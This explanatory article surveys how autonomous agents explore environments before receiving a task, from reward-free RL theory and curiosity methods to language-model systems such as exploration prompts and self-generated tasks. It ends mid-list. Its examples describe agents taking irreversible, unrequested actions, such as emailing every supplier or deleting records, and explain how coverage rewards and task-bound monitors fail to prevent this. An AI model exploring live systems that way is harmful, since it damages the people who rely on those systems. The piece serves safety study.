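# Keeping autonomous agents safe while they explore before being given a goal

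## What does it mean to explore before being given a goal?

In task-free exploration, an autonomous agent learns how an environment works before anyone has assigned it a task there. The agent tries actions, observes what happens and builds up knowledge that it may use later. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error. It now also applies to language-model agents, which are large language models that run in a loop with tools for clicking, typing, running code or calling online services. The risk is that an agent that does not yet know what its actions do will sometimes cause damage by trying them.

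Suppose a company installs a language-model agent in its accounting software on Monday and plans to give the agent its first assignment on Tuesday. The agent has never seen this software, so it has a day to open menus and find out what the buttons do, which should help it make fewer beginner's errors on Tuesday. Most buttons display something harmless, but one emails every supplier. Nobody has told the agent which parts of the software matter, because nobody knows yet what Tuesday's job will be.

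Developers already run agents in roughly this way. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a system in which an agent explores an application before the system generates practice tasks for it. The prompt instructs the agent to keep its exploration "read-only", not to modify, create, delete, send or save anything, and not to finish after a single view. Someone had to write these instructions by hand, whereas a specific task, such as correcting the date on one invoice, would have implied most of them.

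### The loop, in words and in notation

At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment moves to its next state. The state is the full condition of the environment, and the observation is the part the agent can see, so an agent can change something without noticing. In the accounting software, the state includes every database row and the queue of outgoing mail, while the observation may be a single screenshot. *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that explores unfamiliar desktop software, defines its agent as one that acts on observations while the underlying state may be hidden.

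A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it has observed. A reward is a number that the agent is trained to maximise. A safety cost is a second number, which records harm or rule-breaking. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and a safety constraint limits the average total safety cost per episode.

Keeping harm separate from reward lets a designer set an acceptable level of harm directly, instead of guessing how much reward to subtract for it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and sets it too low, the car can earn more by driving recklessly. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm raises the fine until the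 car meets it. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei behind that release, adds that nobody can know in advance what level of safety a given fine will produce.

The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. In the finite-episode form that *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, it consists of

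$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, c, \mu, H),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $r$ the reward function, $c$ the safety-cost function, $\mu$ the distribution of starting states and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. The agent's problem is to find a policy $\pi$ that solves

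$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c(s_h, a_h)\right] \le d.$$

Here $d$ is the limit, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all random outcomes when the agent follows $\pi$. In this model, the agent sees the state. If it sees only observations, its policy has to use the history of those observations.

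Because the constraint limits only the average cost per episode, an agent can satisfy it and still do serious damage in a single episode. Let the cost be 1 for every deleted record, and let $d = 0.1$. An agent that deletes nothing in ninety-nine episodes and ten records in the hundredth meets the limit exactly. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to write a safety constraint, and this one is among the most popular and the most lenient. One of the strictest requires $c(s_h, a_h) \le \xi$ at every step with probability 1, for a fixed threshold $\xi$. When the cost represents something like an injured person, the stricter form is closer to what people mean by "safe".

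### Explore first, plan later

Without the reward $r$, the model still has a constraint but nothing to maximise, so an agent can satisfy it by sitting still. Exploration therefore needs its own aim. In curiosity methods, the agent computes a reward for itself. A second line of work starts from what the agent should be able to do after exploring.

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the second idea its standard form. In the exploration phase, the agent runs $K$ episodes and records states and actions but sees no rewards. In the planning phase, it can no longer interact with the environment. It receives a reward function, possibly one chosen to make the task as hard as possible, and must use the stored data to compute a policy whose expected total reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable. The same data must work for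 every reward function.

Their algorithm meets this demand in four steps:

1. For each state and each step of the episode, invent a reward that pays 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, and train policies to collect it.
2. Pool all the resulting policies, draw from the pool at random, and record what happens.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities $P$ by counting.
4. When the real reward function arrives, plan with the estimated probabilities as though they were the true ones.

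The algorithm can ignore states that the agent is very unlikely to reach under any policy. Jin and colleagues call a state $\delta$-significant at step $h$ if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least $\delta$. If $\delta$ is small enough, states that don't meet this threshold contribute so little to any policy's expected reward that the agent can plan well without having visited them. The agent must visit all the other states, in proportion to how easily it can reach them.

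The definition matters for safety because significance depends only on reachability. The state in which every supplier has been emailed is one click away, so it is highly significant, and step 1 trains a policy to reach it. A guarantee that holds for every possible reward function must also hold for one that rewards sending that email. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, later placed a safety constraint on the exploration phase itself, using a policy already known to be safe.

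An agent also needs more data when it doesn't know the reward. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, Jin and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of $H^5 S^2 A / \varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic and lower-order terms, and they prove that any algorithm needs at least about $H^2 S^2 A / \varepsilon^2$. When the agent knows its reward from the start, about $H^2 S A / \varepsilon^2$ suffice. The lower bound is larger than this by a factor of $S$, so in an environment with a thousand states, preparing for any possible reward takes about a thousand times as much exploration as learning with a known one. If each episode carries some chance of harm, the expected harm grows by the same factor.

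*Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) studies a related problem. Its agent also explores without reward, but it then faces a fixed number $N$ of tasks and never sees their reward functions. It sees only sampled rewards on the transitions it has already collected, much as the operator of a recommendation service sees clicks and viewing times without knowing the formula behind them. The algorithm needs about $\log(N)\, H^5 S A / \varepsilon^2$ episodes. This bound has one fewer factor of $S$ than Jin and colleagues' bound, and it grows only with the logarithm of $N$, which triples between ten tasks and a thousand. Because the agent must estimate each task's rewards from the data, no finite amount of exploration covers an unlimited number of tasks. Jin and colleagues' method can cover them because its agent receives each reward function in full.

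Terminology varies between papers. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), one of several papers that tightened the early bounds, calls the $N$-task setting "reward-agnostic". *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) uses "reward-free" for any method that ignores outside rewards when choosing actions, whether or not a planning phase follows.

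### Why anyone wants this

Jin and colleagues start from the problem that engineers rarely write down the right reward at the first attempt. Engineers try one, look at the behaviour, adjust the reward and train again, and an ordinary algorithm must collect fresh data each time. A single good dataset would serve all the attempts. Zhang and colleagues mention robots that must reach many places, agents that need many skills, and recommendation services whose operators keep changing the balance between conflicting objectives.

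For language-model agents, the motive is closer to the Monday example. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that these agents fail in unfamiliar places because they commit too early to what they learned elsewhere. Their remedy follows the two-phase pattern. The agent explores for a fixed number of steps with no goal and writes a summary of what it found, which is added to the prompt when a task arrives. They let models explore three simulated text worlds for up to 100 steps and counted how many listed checkpoints (places, objects, things one can do with them) each model found. A single small model then attempted tasks using each explorer's notes.

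Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% of the checkpoints on average, and its notes raised the small model's success rate by 8.6 percentage points. Three open-source models without extra training found between 22% and 31%, and their notes lowered the small model's success rate by 0.7 to 2.2 points. So exploration helped only when the agent did it well. Because the agents had no task while they explored, the study is unusually direct evidence on whether such exploration is useful, but it did not measure harm.

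Much other work described as "exploration" does not fully separate exploring from the goal. In Zhu and colleagues' work, for example, the component that decides what to explore is given the target task, so the agent is preparing for a known task. They report that exploring first raised the agent's average partial score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, from 71.97% to 78.98%.

### Three situations that look alike

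The mathematics of reward-free exploration applies equally to simulators and live systems. This may be why discussions of exploration so often fail to distinguish between the two, even though mistakes have very different consequences in each.

When an agent explores in a simulator during training, a mistake wastes only computing time. Ray and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning owes most of its successes to simulators, where an agent can try things without meaningful consequences. *OSExpert* (2026) describes a system that maps the functions of desktop applications one by one. To get back to an earlier screen, the system restarts the environment and replays its stored actions, which works only where a restart undoes everything. The agent can still cause harm later if the simulator left something out. For example, an agent that practised on a copy of the accounting software with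 no mail server has learned that the button for emailing suppliers does nothing, but in the real software that button sends an email.

An agent can *explore the real environment before a task arrives*, as on Monday in the accounting software, and its mistakes then affect whoever depends on that environment. OpenAI gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at the start of training because it hasn't yet learned what to do, and may hit someone working nearby. The arm does have a task, assembling widgets, but at that stage it knows no more about what to do than an agent without one. Restarting does not recall an email or heal an injury. It is also hard to say whether a given risk was worth taking, since the benefit depends on a task that nobody has seen.

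*Open-ended activity with no task to come.* Suppose the company never sends an assignment and leaves the agent to set itself one project after another. Each mistake does as much harm as it would on Monday, but no later planning phase benefits from the exploration. There is also no last episode, which undermines the usual constraint. A limit of $d$ per episode allows an expected total of $Kd$ over $K$ episodes. In the two-phase scheme, $K$ is finite and someone can choose it with the total in mind. Without an end, the total has no bound. At $d = 0.1$ deleted records per episode, for example, ten thousand episodes allow an expected thousand deletions. The agent's own projects can't substitute for an assigned task either, because they carry no information about what anyone else wants.

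### What a task would have settled

An ordinary assignment does much to keep an agent safe, though people seldom notice this. The agent, its designers and its monitors can infer from the assignment what is relevant, what is permitted and when to stop.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a function $H_a(a_t, \mathbf{Tr}_{t-1}, o_0)$ that judges whether a proposed action is relevant, given the history so far and the user's objective $o_0$. For a cooking assistant whose objective is to suggest recipes, the function returns 1 for a search for vegetarian dinners and 0 for a query of the user's medical records, which the objective does not call for. Because $o_0$ is one of its inputs, the function is undefined when there is no objective.

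Working monitors also depend on the agent having a task. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) built one that checks each proposed action of a computer-using agent before it runs. In its best configuration, it classified 85.9% of actions correctly, but all of the agents had tasks. An action passes if it serves the user's instruction, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and plausibly contributes to the task. Exploratory steps pass if they are a genuine attempt to advance the user's goal, whereas opening an unrelated application fails. Before the agent has an instruction, the first and third conditions have nothing to refer to, and every application is equally unrelated.

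Only the condition about consequences remains, and it depends on what someone has authorised. Security engineers rely on the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its job requires. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, consider a request to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent needs only to reach that page and write in its comment box. They point out that this policy is known only once the task is specified. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of sending money, which is right when the user has asked for a refund to go out and theft when the user wanted a summary of the inbox, so a fixed rule for a general-purpose agent is either too loose or too tight.

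The favoured remedy is to derive an agent's permissions from its task. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) generates a policy for each purpose, and *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) computes the permission set when someone assigns the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) now defines least privilege for agents in terms of the current task and context. This approach seems sound once the agent has a task, but while it explores beforehand there is no task to derive permissions from, so it can do whatever its login allows. For example, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), one common type of access token for the code-hosting service GitHub gives an agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository that the user can reach.

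An agent correcting an invoice can stop once the date is right, but an exploring agent needs a separate rule for when to stop. Ye and colleagues set a budget of steps, while Zhu and colleagues let a coordinating model decide when further practice would teach little. Jin and colleagues give a formula for the number of episodes, but it requires knowing how many states the environment has, which nobody knows for accounting software. Leaving the decision to the agent has gone poorly so far. In a simulated household, one of the worlds that Ye and colleagues used, GPT-4.1 quit after 25 of its 100 steps on average, with barely half of the checkpoints found.

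"Explore this software" could be treated as a task, but it doesn't narrow what the agent may do, because an instruction to learn how everything works makes everything relevant. Any limits have to come from rules written without knowing the later job. Some prohibitions don't depend on the task. For example, Ray and colleagues note that a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. A user's standing rules work the same way. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review, describes a system that applies the user's persistent rules first and passes the remaining calls to an assistant that can consult the user. A read-only rule would have stopped the email to the suppliers, but the agent would still not know on Tuesday what the write, send and delete buttons do.

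## How does an agent choose what to explore when nothing is rewarded?

An agent with no task still has to pick an action at every step, and picking at random works badly. In a 3D maze, a randomly acting agent often gets stuck against a wall, and in the accounting software random clicks would mostly open and close the same few menus. The usual remedy is an intrinsic reward, a number that the agent computes from its own experience and learns to maximise as if it came from outside. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, point out that a task reward is a fixed function of the environment, whereas an intrinsic reward depends on the agent's history. For example, clicking a button may produce a large intrinsic reward the first time and none by the hundredth.

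Researchers developed the main methods between 2017 and 2021, using video games and simulated robots. Language-model agents explore differently, but their designers still use the ideas of novelty and coverage.

### Rewarding surprise

One way to reward novelty is to pay the agent whenever it wrongly predicts what happens next. The idea goes back to at least 1991, and Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, turned it into a method that works on raw images. Their agent repeats the same steps throughout training:

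1. A neural network called the encoder compresses the current observation $s_t$ into a short list of features, $\phi(s_t)$.
2. The agent takes an action $a_t$, and the encoder compresses the next observation into $\phi(s_{t+1})$.
3. A forward model predicts the new features from the old ones and the action. Its prediction is $\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1})$.
4. The agent receives a reward proportional to the squared error of that prediction.
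5. The forward model trains on what happened, so the same surprise pays less next time, and the policy trains to collect more reward.

With a scaling factor $\eta$, the reward is

$$r^i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\left\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \right\rVert^2 .$$

The encoder is meant to filter out irrelevant surprises. If the agent had to predict every pixel, leaves moving in a breeze would keep surprising it forever. Pathak and colleagues therefore train the encoder on a separate task, guessing the agent's action from the features before and after it. The leaves' movement doesn't help with this, so training doesn't push the encoder to record it.

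In the accounting software, the agent would probably get a high reward the first time it pressed the button that emails every supplier, because the forward model could not yet predict the result. If the screen then showed only "Done", the model would soon learn to predict that, and the reward would fade. The agent would eventually stop pressing the button, but by then it might have sent several rounds of email. The emails would not affect the reward, because they don't appear on the screen.

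With no reward except curiosity, the agent learned to walk down corridors in a maze from the game Doom and often crossed the whole map. In Super Mario Bros., it got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. It got no further because of a pit 38% of the way through, which takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to clear.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, then tried the method in 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two robot simulations and two mazes. In the main experiments the agents never saw the game score. They also never saw the signal that marks the end of an episode, because it gives away part of the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent rewarded only for each moment it stays alive will get a high score. Without the signal, the agents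 treated death as an ordinary event, "to be avoided only if it is boring".

The results depended on the encoder. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment. The curious agents outscored a random agent in 75% of the Atari games with Pathak and colleagues' trained encoder, and in 70% with an encoder whose random weights never changed. The trained encoder seemed to carry over better to new Mario levels. When the researchers ran 2,048 copies of Mario in parallel, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

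Curiosity does not always lead to sensible behaviour. Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents do well in games partly because designers arrange them so that a player who looks for new things also makes progress. In a few games, such as Atlantis, the curious agent did worse than a random one. The agents also avoided dying because it sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict, so it brought little reward. In an office, deleting a customer database may well produce a screen that the agent has never seen, which would bring a high reward. In the study's two-player Pong, with curious agents on both sides, the rallies grew so long that the Atari emulator began cycling through background colours and stopped responding.

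### Separating novelty from randomness

An agent rewarded for surprise is also rewarded for events that nobody can predict, such as static on a television. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of a large prediction error. The first, too few similar examples in training, is the only one that means the agent has found something new. The other three are that the outcome is random, that the model lacks the information or capacity to predict it, and that training failed to find the best model.

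Their solution was to change what the agent has to predict. A neural network $f$ with fixed random weights turns each observation $x$ into a list of numbers. A second network, $\hat{f}$, learns to reproduce those numbers from the observations that the agent has collected. The reward is the remaining error:

$$r^i(x) = \left\lVert \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \right\rVert^2 .$$

The outputs of $f$ are arbitrary, but they are always the same for the same observation, so the error shrinks as an observation becomes familiar. This holds even when observations occur at random. After enough coin tosses, the agent has seen both heads and tails many times, so neither gives it a bonus for exploring.

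The researchers tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards can lie hundreds of steps apart. Without seeing any game reward, the agent consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run found 21. It explored best when its intrinsic reward carried on past each "game over" as though the game had not ended. The researchers compare this to a human player who attempts a dangerous jump because failing only means playing the early part again. That is reasonable in a game, but the same setting would be reckless for an agent working on live records. Most of the experiments also used about two billion frames of play, which is practical only in a simulator.

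Newer methods use the same principle. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) trains a world model, which learns to predict what actions do, and uses the model's training error as the reward. It outperformed both earlier methods on the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) replaces the fixed target numbers with samples from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent.

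Another way to discount randomness is to train several models and reward the agent where they disagree. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used five forward models with different starting weights, each trained on a different random sample of the agent's experience. For an observation $x_t$ and an action $a_t$, the reward is the variance of their predictions:

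$$r^i_t = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\left\lVert f(x_t, a_t; \theta) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}[f(x_t, a_t; \theta)] \right\rVert^2\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of one model and $\mathbb{E}_{\theta}$ is the average over the models.

Suppose a button displays 0 or 1 at random. Early on, the five models might predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, which gives a variance of 0.04. After many presses they all predict 0.5, so the variance is zero and the agent gets no reward for pressing the button. An agent rewarded for a single model's squared error would keep getting 0.25 per press, because that model would also settle on 0.5 and be wrong by 0.5 every time.

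The formula doesn't contain the next observation, so the agent can work out how much an action would pay before taking it. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, built an agent around this property. It learns a world model, practises inside it, and acts in the environment to reach the places where it expects to learn most. The quantity it tries to maximise is the expected information gain,

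$$G(s, a) = H(z \mid s, a) - H(z \mid s, a, w).$$

Here $z$ is the encoded image that follows action $a$ in state $s$, $w$ stands for the unknown workings of the environment, and $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty. The gain is the total uncertainty about the next image minus the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew $w$. Sekar and colleagues assume that the remaining uncertainty, which is noise, is constant, and they estimate the total uncertainty from the disagreement between five models.

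Their agent applied the explore-first, plan-later scheme to images. It explored simulated robot bodies for a million steps without a reward, and only then received reward functions for tasks such as standing, walking or flipping. On the 20 tasks tested, it performed nearly as well as an agent that had seen the rewards from the start.

An agent that can predict the result of an action could in principle also check whether the action would cause harm before taking it. But the exploration reward is highest where the agent's models disagree most, which is also where its predictions of harm are least reliable.

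### Spreading time evenly

Instead of rewarding individual surprises, a designer can ask the agent to spread its time as evenly as possible over the states it can reach. The measure of evenness is state entropy. If $d(s)$ is the share of its time that the agent spends in state $s$, then

$$H = -\sum_{s} d(s) \ln d(s).$$

Consider a house with four rooms. An agent that spends a quarter of its time in each has entropy $\ln 4 = 1.386$, the highest possible value. An agent that spends 70% of its time in one room and 10% in each of the others has

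$$-0.7 \ln 0.7 - 3 \times 0.1 \ln 0.1 = 0.250 + 0.691 \approx 0.940 .$$

An agent that never leaves its first room has entropy zero.

*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) gives an algorithm for raising this number. The algorithm estimates how much time the current mix of policies spends in each state, computes a reward that is higher in less-visited states, finds a policy that does well on that reward, and adds the policy to the mix. After enough rounds, the mix covers the rooms almost evenly.

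Estimating $d(s)$ is easy with four rooms, but an agent that sees camera images or screenshots may never see exactly the same one twice. The usual substitute is the distance from an observation to its nearest neighbours. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) illustrates that observations from rarely visited regions tend to lie further from their neighbours. *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate* (2020) uses such distances to train a single exploration policy without modelling $d(s)$.

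Seo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration*, made the calculation cheap enough for images. For $N$ observations $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the entropy estimate depends, apart from constants, on the average

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \left\lVert x_i - x_i^{k\text{-NN}} \right\rVert ,$$

where $x_i^{k\text{-NN}}$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $x_i$. Their agent passes each image through an encoder with fixed random weights to get a short list of numbers $y_i$, and pays itself

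$$r^i(s_i) = \ln\left(\left\lVert y_i - y_i^{k\text{-NN}} \right\rVert + 1\right).$$

The researchers use $k = 3$. If the third-nearest neighbour is 0.1 away, the reward is $\ln 1.1 = 0.095$, and if it is 5 away, the reward is $\ln 6 = 1.79$. Because the encoder never changes, the distance between two images stays the same throughout training, which the researchers found made learning more stable. They also trained agents on this reward alone, and those agents later learned tasks from less data.

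Entropy treats every state alike, which is a problem when one of them is dangerous. Suppose one of the four rooms contains an open stairwell. An agent that avoids that room and divides its time evenly among the other three has entropy $\ln 3 = 1.099$. That is higher than the lopsided agent's 0.940, but to reach the maximum of 1.386 the agent has to spend a quarter of its time in the room with the stairwell. A reward for surprise disappears once the agent has learned a room, but a maximum-entropy policy keeps returning to every room for as long as it runs. The entropy formula contains no safety constraint, though a designer can add one to the objective.

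### How language-model agents explore

A language model already has some knowledge of kitchens and menus, so it doesn't need millions of steps to learn that doors open. It can also follow instructions to explore. In their prompt, Ye and colleagues tell the agent to explore systematically, try different actions and keep track of which ones are reversible. The agent must not assume that it knows how an action behaves, but must "execute it and observe the actual result".

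This is good advice in a simulated kitchen, where prior knowledge can mislead and mistakes do no harm. It would be bad advice in the accounting software, because an agent that followed it strictly would delete something before learning that deletion is irreversible.

Other systems have the agent produce its own tasks. Their purpose is usually to create training data, because reinforcement learning needs tasks to practise on and few environments come with any. Mai, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *CuES*, describe the starting point as a sandbox with states, actions and transition probabilities, but no reward. The system works in five stages:

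1. It reads a description of the environment and lists the objects and actions worth attention. A user can add requirements or example goals, but doesn't have to.
2. An agent explores, with a preference for actions that its memory does not show it trying before in a similar state.
3. Another model looks through the record of what happened and turns stretches of it into tasks. If the agent happened to log in to a music service, list the genres and follow an artist, that sequence becomes an assignment.
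4. An agent attempts each task, and a judge model discards the failures.
5. The system writes easier versions of the surviving tasks by adding hints.

Mai and colleagues judge the tasks by whether an agent can carry them out, how varied they are, and how closely they resemble the tasks of interest. With the standard settings, 62% of the tasks passed the check in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, but only 17% did in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Training on the results still raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average success rate on three benchmarks from 23.2% to 51.2%.

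None of the three criteria concerns harm. "Delete all the playlists" could easily pass the check, and the quality check would then make the agent do it again. This is harmless in a sandbox that someone can reset, but on live accounts the agent would carry out every harmful task it discovered at least twice.

In *Learn-by-interact* (2025), agents attempt tasks drawn from an application's documentation. A model then writes new instructions to fit what the agents actually did, a step called backward construction. Across coding, web and desktop tests, the resulting data improved Claude 3.5's results by up to 12.2% when included as examples in the prompt, and improved the results of Codestral-22B, a smaller model, by up to 19.5% when used for training.

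*Explorer* (Pahuja, Lu and colleagues, 2025) ran its agents on live websites instead. One model looks at a homepage, proposes a vague task and takes the first step. A second model chooses each further action and makes the task more specific as it goes. On Amazon, for example, "Find today's deals" became a task to proceed to checkout with a particular discounted router. A third model summarises what happened, and a fourth decides whether it counts as a success. The system recorded about 175,000 attempts, of which 94,000 were successful, at a cost of 28 cents per success. The agents had tasks while they acted, but they made up those tasks themselves rather than receiving them from a person.

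Because the websites were real, Pahuja and colleagues prompted the agents to stop at login pages, payment requests and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The researchers also filtered out violent and explicit sites, spread out requests to avoid overloading any site, and checked whether a sample of the recordings complied with the sites' access policies. Stopping at payment requests prevents the most obvious accident, an unwanted purchase. But the rule works only if the model obeys its prompt, and it doesn't cover actions that need neither an account nor money, such as submitting a contact form that sends a message to a real person.

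### Training an agent for coverage

Ye and colleagues' *Look Before You Leap* treats exploration as a skill that researchers can measure and train directly. Its three text worlds are ALFWorld, a simulated household; ScienceWorld, where an agent can run simple experiments; and TextCraft, where an agent gathers materials and combines them using recipes it has to discover.

For each world, a program reads the game's internal state and compiles the list of checkpoints $c_1, \dots, c_M$. Coverage is the share of them that appears in the agent's exploration record $\tau$:

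$$\mathrm{ECC}(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[c_i \in \tau].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the agent reached the checkpoint and 0 otherwise. The program checks this by matching text, without using a model to judge the result. A place counts as reached when the agent receives its description, and an object counts when it turns up after the agent interacts with or examines something. An action counts only when the agent carries it out successfully.

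On this measure, GPT-4.1 averaged 49.3%, below Claude Opus 4.5's 89.5% but well above the small open models. Claude Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025, so current models may well do better.

Surprisingly, reinforcement learning on tasks alone made the small models explore less. Average coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. In one example, a task-trained model looked at a bedroom once, typed "done" and stopped. It then wrote a general description of households and noted that it still needed to explore.

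Ye and colleagues therefore mixed exploration into the training. For every five attempts at a task, the model made one attempt at exploration, with coverage as its only reward. The algorithm runs eight attempts from the same starting point and compares each reward $R^{(i)}$ with the rest of the group:

$$A^{(i)} = \frac{R^{(i)} - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Attempts that covered more than average become more likely, and the others become less likely.

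The table shows the average success rate (%) on tasks in the three worlds. In the columns marked "after exploring", the model first explored without a task, then attempted the tasks using its own notes.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, no exploration | Qwen2.5-7B, after exploring | Qwen3-4B, no exploration | Qwen3-4B, after exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 24.2 | 23.4 | 21.2 |
| Tasks only | 68.4 | 67.4 | 73.9 | 73.5 |
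| Exploration only | 39.0 | 43.1 | 48.7 | 52.1 |
| Tasks and exploration | 70.9 | 73.1 | 77.2 | 79.5 |

Qwen3-4B doubled its success rate after training only on coverage, without practising any tasks. Learning how an environment responds seems to be a large part of learning to act in it. In failed attempts, task-trained models repeated actions 63.4% of the time, compared with 24.9% after mixed training. The mixed model also did better when the researchers moved objects, changed how containers worked or added decoys to the household.

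The exploration phase itself added only about two points to the mixed models' success. In the household world, where Ye and colleagues report the spread between runs, Qwen3-4B gained 2.2 points with a spread of a little over one point, so the effect is probably real but small. The ratio of tasks to exploration also matters. With five explorations for every task attempt, exploring first lowered success in that world from 79.5% to 73.2%.

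When explorers had only ten steps, their notes lowered the success of the model that used them, however the explorers had been trained. So although a short exploration gives the agent fewer chances to break something, it may leave the agent with notes that make its later work worse. More coverage doesn't guarantee better notes, though. After task-only training, Qwen3-4B covered less than before, but its notes lowered success by less.

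### What the scores leave out

Coverage counts discoveries and subtracts nothing for damage. If two agents each reach 90 of a program's 100 checkpoints, both score 90%, even if one also wiped ten customer records. The problem is worse for actions, which count only after the agent has carried them out. Suppose a button that emails every supplier has a warning next to it. An agent that read the warning and left the button alone would score one point lower than if it had pressed it, so training on coverage would push the agent towards pressing.

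A designer could subtract a penalty for damage, or measure damage separately and constrain it. Recording damage in the text worlds would take little extra work, because the program that builds the checkpoints already extracts the valid actions. Someone could mark the irreversible ones and count how often each explorer takes them. A benchmark could then report both coverage and damage, and show whether Claude Opus 4.5 covers more than the small models because it explores more intelligently or because it tries everything.

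Ye and colleagues recognise that better explorers may interact with their environments in unexpected ways. For practical use, they recommend permission control, monitoring, constrained environments and human oversight of high-stakes actions. Their experiments do not test these safeguards. Permission control is hard to set up before a task exists. A constrained environment avoids that problem because its designer only has to decide what the agent must not be able to reach.

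## What can go wrong when no task limits the exploration?

An agent that explores without a task can cause harm in several ways. Researchers have seen some of these in games and simulators, while others are supported only by theory or argument. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, noted that there was a lot of theoretical work on the risks of intrinsic rewards but little empirical study.

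### Actions that nobody can undo

Exploring means taking actions whose consequences the agent doesn't yet understand, and some consequences are permanent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists this as one of five research problems and gives the example of an office cleaning robot. The robot should try different ways of mopping, but it should never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Common exploration rules don't separate safe experiments from dangerous ones. Some pick actions at random, and others assume that an untried action will turn out well. Amodei and colleagues suggest that more systematic exploration could do even more harm, because the agent may follow a bad plan for many steps without random actions interrupting it. Curiosity and coverage methods are systematic in this sense.

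The case for this mechanism is mostly argument, with some theory showing that, under certain assumptions, an agent that never stops trying everything is eventually destroyed or incapacitated. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) gives a smaller example with two actions, one with unlimited upside and the other with unlimited downside. An agent that can't tell them apart has to try one to find out, and with a single wrong try it may lose more than it can ever recover.

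Prior knowledge can help an agent avoid dangerous actions. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about them. It takes very little knowledge of tigers to know that the book is safer. A language model can predict what a button marked "Delete all" does, but not what an unlabelled icon does. Engineers can also write fixed rules, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is unlikely for an agent running a power grid.

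Amodei and colleagues describe six other approaches:

- Judge the agent by its worst or most variable results, as well as its average reward.
- Start from an expert's demonstrations, so that the agent has less to find out.
- Explore in a simulator, then act more cautiously in the real world.
- Explore freely only where the agent can recover from even the worst action, as a drone can when it is far above the ground.
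- Allow only actions from which a trusted policy could recover.
- Ask a person before taking a risky action.

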